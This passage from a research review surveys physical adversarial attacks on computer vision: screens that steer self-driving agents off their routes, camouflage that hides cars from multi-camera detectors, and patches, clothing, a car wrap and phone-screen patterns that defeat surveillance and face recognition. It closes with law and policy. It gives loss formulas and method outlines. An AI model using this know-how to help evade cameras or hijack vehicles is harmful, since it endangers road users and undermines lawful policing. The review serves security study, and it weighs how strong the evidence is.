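| Blur | Every frame | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| Blur | Every 4th | 18.0 | 26.1 |
| Blur | Every 11th | 36.0 | 70.0 |
| Strong interference | Every frame | 0.3 | 60.0 |
| Strong interference | Every 4th | 100 | 12.6 |
| Strong interference | Every 11th | 21.6 | 100 |

The blur results are consistent, and Transfuser did poorly even with undamaged lidar data. The interference results are erratic. Interfuser scored higher under some attacks than it did without one, because in the run without an attack it drove so cautiously that it ran out of time. All the scores come from one route of 1,130 metres, and many are exact products of the penalties, which suggests a single run per setting. They show that camera errors can reach the controls, but they don't reliably measure how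 often this happens. Sahu and colleagues credit Interfuser's smaller losses to a safety controller that restricts its actions.

*Beyond Crash* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that tries to change where a car goes without causing a crash. The attacker drives ahead of the victim, and a screen on the back of the attacker's car shows patterns that each push the victim's steering in a particular direction. A rear-facing camera tracks how the victim responds, and software changes the pattern to correct any drift from the attacker's route.

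In CARLA, this attack led the victim to the attacker's destination on 34 of 39 routes for each of two driving agents, SimLingo and TCP. The success rate was lower on routes with three junctions, at 10 of 13 for both agents. A screen on the car in front has an advantage over a roadside sign because it stays at roughly the same distance from the victim, so it stays about the same size in the image.

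The imaging conditions still mattered. On one route, the attack failed in three of 14 combinations of weather and light. Heavy rain blurred the pattern in two of them, and in the third, low sunlight reflected off the attacker's car and shifted the pattern's colours.

The attacker in the main tests knew the network's weights, and the victim relied mainly on one front camera. Sun and colleagues suggest checking the car's behaviour against maps and satellite positioning as a defence. A taxi service that compared the car's position with its booked route could notice the diversion at the first wrong turn.

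### Small physical cars

Sun and colleagues also tested the method indoors on a model car that a TCP agent was steering straight ahead. A phone screen on another model car showed the patterns. On one track, the "left" pattern turned the steering an average of 20.5 degrees to the left, and the "right" pattern turned it an average of 13.1 degrees to the right. The patterns therefore affected steering through a real screen and camera, but the experiment did not test whether they could hijack a route.

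In *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026) projected false lane lines onto a track in front of a small robot car. This moved the steering by an average of 0.27 on the car's own scale, compared with 0.72 when they overwrote the steering command in software. The car had one camera and no sensor fusion, and it drove at 1 to 2 metres per second.

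Most of their other attacks assumed that the attacker had already broken into the car's software. One ran PGD on the car's own processor and moved the steering by 0.42, but it also cut the frame rate by 68.5 per cent, so the delay may have caused part of the error. With the settings they describe, each pixel started at a random value, and ten steps could change it by only a tenth of the random range. The pattern was therefore mostly strong random noise, so the test is weak evidence about optimised attacks.

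### Six cameras and one map

Many recent driving systems combine images from cameras around the car into a bird's-eye-view (BEV) map, a grid of the surroundings seen from above. A network then uses this map to locate vehicles in three dimensions. A small patch has less influence on these systems because it covers only part of a vehicle and may not be visible from another angle.

Lyu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception*, covered the whole vehicle instead. They rendered a painted car as six cameras would see it and computed the BEV map, B_adv. They then computed the map of the same scene without the car, B_no. The optimiser changes the paint to reduce

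L = average of | B_adv − B_no | over the area around the car

If the difference reached zero, the map would contain no trace of the car there. The researchers had to restrict the calculation to that area because the car covers only about 3 per cent of the map. When they used the whole map, the average precision of the detector BEVFormer fell only from 0.618 to 0.612. With the restriction, it fell to 0.191. An earlier patch designed for 3D detectors lowered it only to 0.601.

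The physical test used a full-size Audi with the printed camouflage stuck on it, photographed with a six-camera rig. The table shows how often a detector missed the camouflaged car in cases where it had found the car in normal paint. CNCA is an older camouflage designed against ordinary image detectors.

| Detector | CNCA | New camouflage |
|---|---|---|
| BEVFormer-base (used to design the new camouflage) | 30.0% | 49.6% |
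| BEVFormer-small | 29.5% | 47.0% |
| BEVDet-R50 | 42.8% | 64.4% |
| BEVDet-R50-CBGS | 35.0% | 42.1% |

Using several cameras doesn't make a car immune to these attacks. One network combines the six images, and each camera covers a mostly different part of the surroundings, so the images are not six independent checks.

The danger is harder to judge from these rates. A detection counted only if its box overlapped the true one by at least half of their combined area, so a misplaced box counted as a miss even though a car might still brake for it. The physical test also didn't compare the attack with a random pattern or include a tracker or planner. At a miss rate of about 50 per cent, a tracker that requires four detections in a row could still pick up the car on many approaches.

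### Fleets that share a camera

Phan and colleagues showed that an attack can fool a network when its images come from one ISP but not when they come from others. No published experiment appears to have tested this on several cars of the same model, so any conclusion about fleets is an inference.

Cars in a fleet usually have the same camera model, ISP settings and neural network. An attacker could buy or rent one car, train a proxy of its imaging pipeline and use the proxy to design a sign that fools the rest of the fleet. Other makes of car would drive past the sign without trouble. This would make the attack harder to diagnose, since an investigator with a different camera might find nothing wrong. The fleet's operator could detect it more easily, because several of its cars failing at the same place would be a strong clue.

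Cars with the same camera model can still capture different images of the same scene. Lenses vary slightly in manufacture, and windscreens, mounting angles, dirt and automatic exposure add further differences. These differences might stop a faint camera-specific pattern from working. A software update that changed the ISP settings or the neural network could also stop the attack across the whole fleet.

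Mixing camera models across a fleet would help mainly against faint patterns of this kind, not against patches such as CAP.

### What the rules require

UN Regulation No. 155 is the main binding rule on vehicle cybersecurity. Before a vehicle type can be approved for sale, its manufacturer must run a certified system for managing cyber risks and show that the vehicle type is protected. According to VicOne's *UN R155 compliance*, the regulation has applied to all new vehicles in the European Union since July 2024 and to new vehicle types in Great Britain since June 2026. The United States does not apply it.

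The regulation's definitions are broad enough to include adversarial patterns. It defines a threat as any potential cause of an unwanted incident that may lead to harm, and a vulnerability as a weakness that a threat can exploit (EUR-Lex, 2025). A printed patch fits the first definition, and a network that misreads it fits the second.

The list of threats in Annex 5 focuses more on conventional hacking. Trend Micro's *A Roadmap to Secure Connected Cars* counts 69 attack vectors in it, including attacks on back-end servers and communication channels. One entry covers manipulating what a sensor records, such as by holding a magnet against a gearbox sensor. In June 2023 the UN's vehicle forum adopted a supplement to improve the explanations and examples of spoofing, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2023).

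Manufacturers must also consider relevant threats not on the list. But the regulation mainly governs how they assess and manage risks. It sets no minimum accuracy under adversarial attack, so two manufacturers could both comply after testing their cameras very differently.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, is a voluntary specification for the safety of AI in road vehicles. It deals with unsafe behaviour caused by an AI component's shortcomings or faults, whereas Regulation No. 155 deals with attacks. An adversarial patch is relevant to both, because it is an attack that exploits a shortcoming of the network. A manufacturer with separate safety and security teams therefore has to decide which team will test for it.

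## What do these attacks mean for surveillance cameras?

Patterns on cardboard, vinyl and phone screens have made surveillance software fail to detect people and a car, and misidentify faces. Two of the tests used commercial cameras, but both tests were small, and in one the attack worked only after the testers covered the car's windows.

A surveillance system also has more chances than a car to recover from a missed detection. A car that misses a stop sign has a few seconds to correct the error. A surveillance system can miss someone in most frames and still raise an alarm from a single frame in which it detects them, and a person can watch the recording days later.

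### The 40-centimetre patch

Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, described a square of printed cardboard, about 40 centimetres wide, that hides the person holding it from the detector YOLOv2. Earlier physical attacks on detectors had mostly targeted stop signs, which all look alike. People differ in build, clothing and pose, so the researchers trained the patch on many photographs of pedestrians, pasting it onto the centre of each person and adjusting it to reduce

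L = α · L_nps + β · L_tv + L_obj

L_obj is the highest objectness score in the picture, where objectness is the detector's confidence that a box contains an object of any kind. L_nps is large when the patch contains colours that a printer can't reproduce, and L_tv is large when neighbouring pixels differ sharply. The weights α and β balance the three terms. Random changes to the patch simulated the camera's effects, as in EOT.

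The researchers also tried lowering the detector's score for the class "person", either alone or multiplied by the objectness score. One patch made to lower the combined score came to resemble a teddy bear, which is another class that YOLOv2 can detect. The table shows how many people the detector still found with each patch in digital tests, out of those it had found without one.

| Patch | People still detected |
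|---|---|
| Random noise | 87.1% |
| Optimised against the class score | 77.6% |
| Optimised against class score and objectness together | 39.3% |
| Optimised against objectness | 26.5% |

Thys and colleagues filmed people holding the printed patch and judged that it worked quite well, but they gave no counts. The patch had to stay near the middle of the body, and it transferred poorly to Faster R-CNN.

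The patch worked less well in later tests. Wei and colleagues, who call it AdvPatch, found that it hid the person carrying it in under a fifth of their photographs. T-shirts that went on sale after the patch spread online did no better, according to the headline of Quartz's *Anti-surveillance t-shirts don't fool security cameras*. Cloth wrinkles, which changes the pattern printed on it. Quartz also describes a research shirt, designed using a model of this wrinkling, that evaded detection 63 per cent of the time.

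A camera may also capture only part of a patch on clothing. Hu (2022), in *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World*, points out that if the patch is repeated across the fabric to compensate, the camera captures fragments of several copies, which weakens the attack. Hu instead designed a texture for whole garments and tested it on a dress, a T-shirt and a skirt against YOLOv2.

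### What the evader can't control

Like most outside attackers, someone avoiding surveillance seldom knows the system's camera, network or confidence threshold. They also get no feedback. A driver, for example, can't tell whether a roadside plate reader has logged the car.

The camera's fixed position partly makes up for this. Its height, angle and background stay the same, and the evader can often choose which way to approach. Thys and colleagues suggest that an attacker with footage from the location could train a patch for that scene, which they expect to work better than a general one.

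Distance quickly shrinks a patch to a few pixels. Suppose a camera records 1,920 pixels across a 90-degree field of view, and the software shrinks each frame to 640 pixels for the detector. A 40-centimetre patch then has these widths:

| Distance | Width in the recorded frame | Width at the detector |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 77 pixels | 26 pixels |
| 20 m | 19 pixels | 6 pixels |
| 50 m | 8 pixels | 3 pixels |

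At 50 metres, the image retains almost none of the adversarial pattern. But the person is also only about 11 pixels tall in the detector's input, so the detector may miss them with or without the pattern. A test therefore has to include people without patterns at the same distance to isolate the pattern's effect.

Video codecs such as H.264 discard fine detail much as JPEG does, and they discard more when bandwidth is limited. This weakens faint perturbations more than bold patches such as CAP. Some cameras run the detector on the image before compressing it, while other systems analyse the compressed stream on a server, so a pattern that fools one may fail against the other.

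At night, many cameras light the scene with near-infrared lamps and record in shades of grey. Dyes that contrast strongly in daylight can reflect near-infrared about equally, which makes the pattern fade or disappear. Ordinary printed colours also do little against thermal cameras. Some people coat their number plates to reflect a camera's flash back at it, but Motor1's *Woman Notices Flock Cameras. Then She Does Something Drastic* reports a warning that an infrared flash may be too weak for this, and that headlights, streetlights or sunlight can reduce the effect.

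A second camera usually views the wearer from a different angle, which matters more than whether it is a different model. A camera behind the wearer cannot see a patch on the chest, whereas CAP's results suggest that mixing camera models alone would not restore detection. Suppose a garment defeats each of three cameras on 80 per cent of visits. If the cameras fail independently, the wearer evades all three on 51 per cent of visits. If they do not, the figure could be anywhere from 40 to 80 per cent, depending on how often the cameras fail together.

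Staying in view for longer also makes evasion harder. A person in view for ten seconds at 15 frames per second appears in 150 frames, and a pattern that works in 96 per cent of them leaves six detections. One may be enough to trigger an alarm, though a system that requires several in a row might still miss the person. Zhou, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Physically Realistic Sequence-Level Adversarial Clothing for Robust Human-Detection Evasion*, argue that most wearable attacks fail over long videos because their designers optimise them frame by frame, while the wearer moves and the garment deforms. Zhou, Chan and colleagues optimise their own attack over whole sequences.

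The last difference is that surveillance systems keep a recording. Anyone who reviews it will see the person and probably notice the odd clothing. Police can also run newer software on old footage, so a pattern has to work against later detectors as well as the current one.

### A wrapped Toyota and a Flock camera

Flock Safety sells automatic licence plate readers to police departments across the United States. The cameras photograph passing vehicles, and the software checks their plates against law-enforcement databases. Flock says it can also identify a vehicle by its make, colour, damage, roof rack or decals, according to Carscoops' *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota*. Finding a vehicle, reading its plate and describing it are separate tasks, and an attack may defeat only one of them.

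Bill Swearingen, who founded the security company SIXCYBER, aimed at the first. His project, noRecognition, uses a model that generates a pattern, tests it against detection software, adjusts it and tries again. He presented the project on 7 August 2026 at Def Con, a hacking conference in Las Vegas, after about 31 million such tests. He and Donut Media, a YouTube channel about cars, had covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris in one of the patterns and driven it past a Flock camera.

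Swearingen told TechCrunch, "We proved it was effective," as quoted in TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026). *An "invisible" car?* (Cluley, 2026) reports that the camera filmed the car but its detection software logged nothing. The wrap left the number plate uncovered, so the failure was in vehicle detection, not plate reading. However, Swearingen said the wheels had been a problem.

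Donut Media's video, which Carscoops (2026) described in September, makes the result look weaker. The camera detected the unwrapped Yaris as a vehicle with over 90 per cent confidence. It still detected the car when the bodywork was covered, and at some moments the pattern seemed to have no effect. The camera failed to trigger only when the team covered the windows as well. According to Swearingen, the camera saves a picture only if its confidence is at least 75 per cent, so the wrap had to lower it by about 15 points.

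That last step needs a control. Windows are a strong sign that an object is a car, so plain vinyl over the glass might have lowered the score by itself. Driving the same car past in a single-colour wrap, windows included, would show whether it did. The project already uses a similar control for clothing, testing each garment against a solid black one that covers the same area, according to *DarkCogswell* (2026), a summary of the project's research published by the amateur-radio site hamradio.my.

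None of this coverage gives the number of passes or the number of failures, so we can't calculate a success rate from it. It also doesn't include how often the camera misses an ordinary car. Neither Carscoops nor Cluley reports any response from Flock to the test.

Swearingen also says his patterns have defeated all 11 open-source detection algorithms he tried, including software associated with Flock's readers, Axon's body cameras and Clearview AI's face recognition. In Fast Company Middle East's *AI security cameras are everywhere. Can these garments scramble them all?* (2026), he calls beating a single model "a solved problem" but says he is still looking for one pattern that works across many.

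The evidence may not be about cars. The 11 systems that hamradio.my lists are five person detectors, four face detectors and two face-recognition networks. One of the person detectors came from the firmware of a commercial camera, and garment patterns evaded it in 148 of 240 digital tests, or 62 per cent. This result is useful for clothing but provides little evidence about cars such as the Yaris.

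Accounts of the demonstration also leave unclear whether the camera keeps a picture of the car. TechSpot and Cluley stress that the camera goes on recording, so the driver would avoid an automatic alert but a person could still find the car in the recording. Swearingen's description suggests that the camera stores nothing below its threshold, in which case there may be no picture to review.

Benn Jordan, a YouTuber, has attacked the plate-reading step instead. The Decoder describes his method as adding noise that people can't see, and Carscoops describes a clear sticker that leaves the plate legible to the eye. A car with this sticker would still appear in searches by make, colour or roof rack. A one-of-a-kind wrap, by contrast, makes the car easy to pick out if a camera detects it even once.

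### A phone screen in front of a face

Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues (2026), in *From Pixels to Reality*, tested an attack called DiPA on an unnamed commercial face-recognition camera. The user holds a phone near their mouth, and its screen shows a patch computed from their own photograph. The aim is dodging, meaning the camera should still find a face but fail to recognise whose it is.

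A face-recognition network F turns a picture into a list of numbers, and two pictures match if their lists point in nearly the same direction. The cosine similarity, cos, measures this and equals 1 for identical directions. DiPA looks for the patch p that minimises

Σ_i cos( F_i(x with p), F_i(x) )

Here x is the user's photograph, and the sum runs over three public networks, ArcFace, CosFace and MagFace. The attack uses no model of the camera and no feedback from it. It relies on transfer from these networks to the camera's own network.

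Five volunteers each had five patches per method and showed every patch to the camera five times. The table includes three older attacks, which the researchers also displayed on the phone. Lower similarity means a stronger attack on Face++, an online recognition service.

| Method | Similarity on Face++ | Wrong identity on the camera | Confidence that a face is present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sibling-Attack | 0.804 | 24% | 43.9 |
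| FaceOff | 0.787 | 24% | 52.0 |
| AdvMask | 0.784 | 28% | 56.3 |
| DiPA with smoothing | 0.755 | 56% | 61.6 |
| DiPA without smoothing | 0.777 | 48% | 62.6 |

DiPA succeeded about twice as often as the older attacks and left the face easier to detect. Leonenkova and colleagues say that a black screen, a white screen or a random pattern does not prevent correct recognition. This suggests that the attack doesn't work only by covering the mouth, but they give no counts for these controls.

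They also argue that a screen, unlike a printer, makes smoothing unnecessary, and that dropping it helps the patch transfer to unknown systems. But in their results, the smoothed patch did better on the camera and on both online systems. The camera's optics and processing may average away fine detail, which would explain this, but a gap of eight points is too small to establish it.

There were 125 presentations per method, but every success rate on the camera is an exact multiple of 1/25, so the researchers may have scored each of the 25 patches only once. With only 25 results per method, the 95 per cent confidence interval would be 37 to 73 per cent for the best version and 14 to 48 per cent for AdvMask.

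A successful DiPA attack on a door camera locks out a person who was entitled to enter, but doesn't let an intruder in. Going unrecognised would matter more on a camera that searches a crowd for wanted people, but holding a phone to the mouth for the whole walk would attract attention, and nobody has tested the attack at the distance of such a camera. The researchers told the manufacturer about the attack and did not test proprietary defences.

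### Privacy and policing

Swearingen presents his patterns as a way to "opt out of being tracked", and says he felt uneasy about attending a protest because cameras might follow him. Clare Garvie of New York University's Policing Project says in Michigan Public's *Amid intense backlash, people are vandalizing Flock surveillance cameras* (2026) that police can use the records to look back at where any driver was at a given time, including trips to a doctor or a daycare centre.

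Mistakes and abuse strengthen the case against surveillance cameras. Jalopnik's *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms* (2026) reports that police officers have used Flock's camera system to stalk their wives. It also cites a Los Angeles police audit in which 32 per cent of Flock's stolen-car alerts were false. Drivers cannot consent to such a system or withdraw from it, except by not driving.

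Police leaders answer that the cameras find stolen vehicles and missing people, and Michigan Public mentions a preliminary study suggesting that they deter car theft. A pattern that hides a protester would hide a thief just as well, and Thys and colleagues warned that intruders could use their patch to get past security cameras. According to OPB (2026), which ran the same story, Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, says that people with concerns should go to their city council. Many have, and the campaign group DeFlock counts at least 100 cities that have switched off the cameras or cancelled contracts with Flock or similar companies.

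In *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems*, security writer Schneier (2026) doubts that the patterns work, though both sides tend to assume they do. He calls such clothing mostly "security theater", because nobody has tested it seriously and a software update could undo it, and he worries that people will mistakenly rely on it. Simon Weckert, an artist who designed a camouflage shirt, acknowledges that his demonstrations use a generic open-source YOLO detector and that the shirt doesn't necessarily defeat face recognition (MWN Lifestyle, 2026).

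Swearingen keeps his strongest patterns offline so that manufacturers can't train their detectors on them. This is a reasonable precaution, given how well retraining worked against CAP, but it also prevents independent researchers from checking his claims.

On present evidence, these attacks seem to pose only a modest threat to policing. Stealing a set of plates is cheaper than wrapping a car and far less conspicuous. RAND, a research organisation that studied military uses, concluded that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the US Department of Defense than academic work implies. For the same reasons, the attacks seem to give ordinary people only modest protection from surveillance. Limits on what data police may keep would protect every driver without anyone having to wrap a car. In 2026 Flock cut its default storage period from a month to a week, although police can keep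 data linked to a case number for longer. The ACLU, a civil-liberties organisation, had recommended 48 hours.

### Number plates and the EU's AI Act

Cluley notes that obscuring a number plate is illegal, and leaves open whether a wrap on the bodywork might one day become an offence too. Some state laws explicitly protect machine reading. California's Vehicle Code forbids devices that impair the recognition of a plate by law enforcement's electronic readers. Florida forbids coatings and covers that interfere with recording a plate's details, and knowingly violating this ban has been a crime since October 2025. Under such laws, a clear sticker that confuses only the software would probably be illegal even though people can read the plate. A wrap that doesn't cover the plate falls outside these provisions, but states also restrict what drivers may put over their windows, and the Yaris evaded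 the camera only with its windows covered.

The European Union regulates the maker of the system instead of the person evading it. Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be resilient against attempts to exploit their weaknesses. Where appropriate, their providers must take measures against "adversarial examples", which the Act describes as inputs designed to cause a model to make a mistake.

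Whether this requirement applies depends on what a camera is for. The high-risk list includes remote biometric identification, such as searching a crowd for known faces. It excludes systems that only verify a person's claimed identity, for example to open a door, so a camera like the one in the DiPA test could be exempt. The biometric category also doesn't cover detectors that only draw boxes around people, because they don't identify anyone, or plate readers, because they don't use biometric data.

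Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these duties start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for biometric systems, so the current start date depends on any later amendments. The original Act also exempts most systems already on the market until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Like the UN's vehicle rules, Article 15 sets no minimum accuracy under attack.
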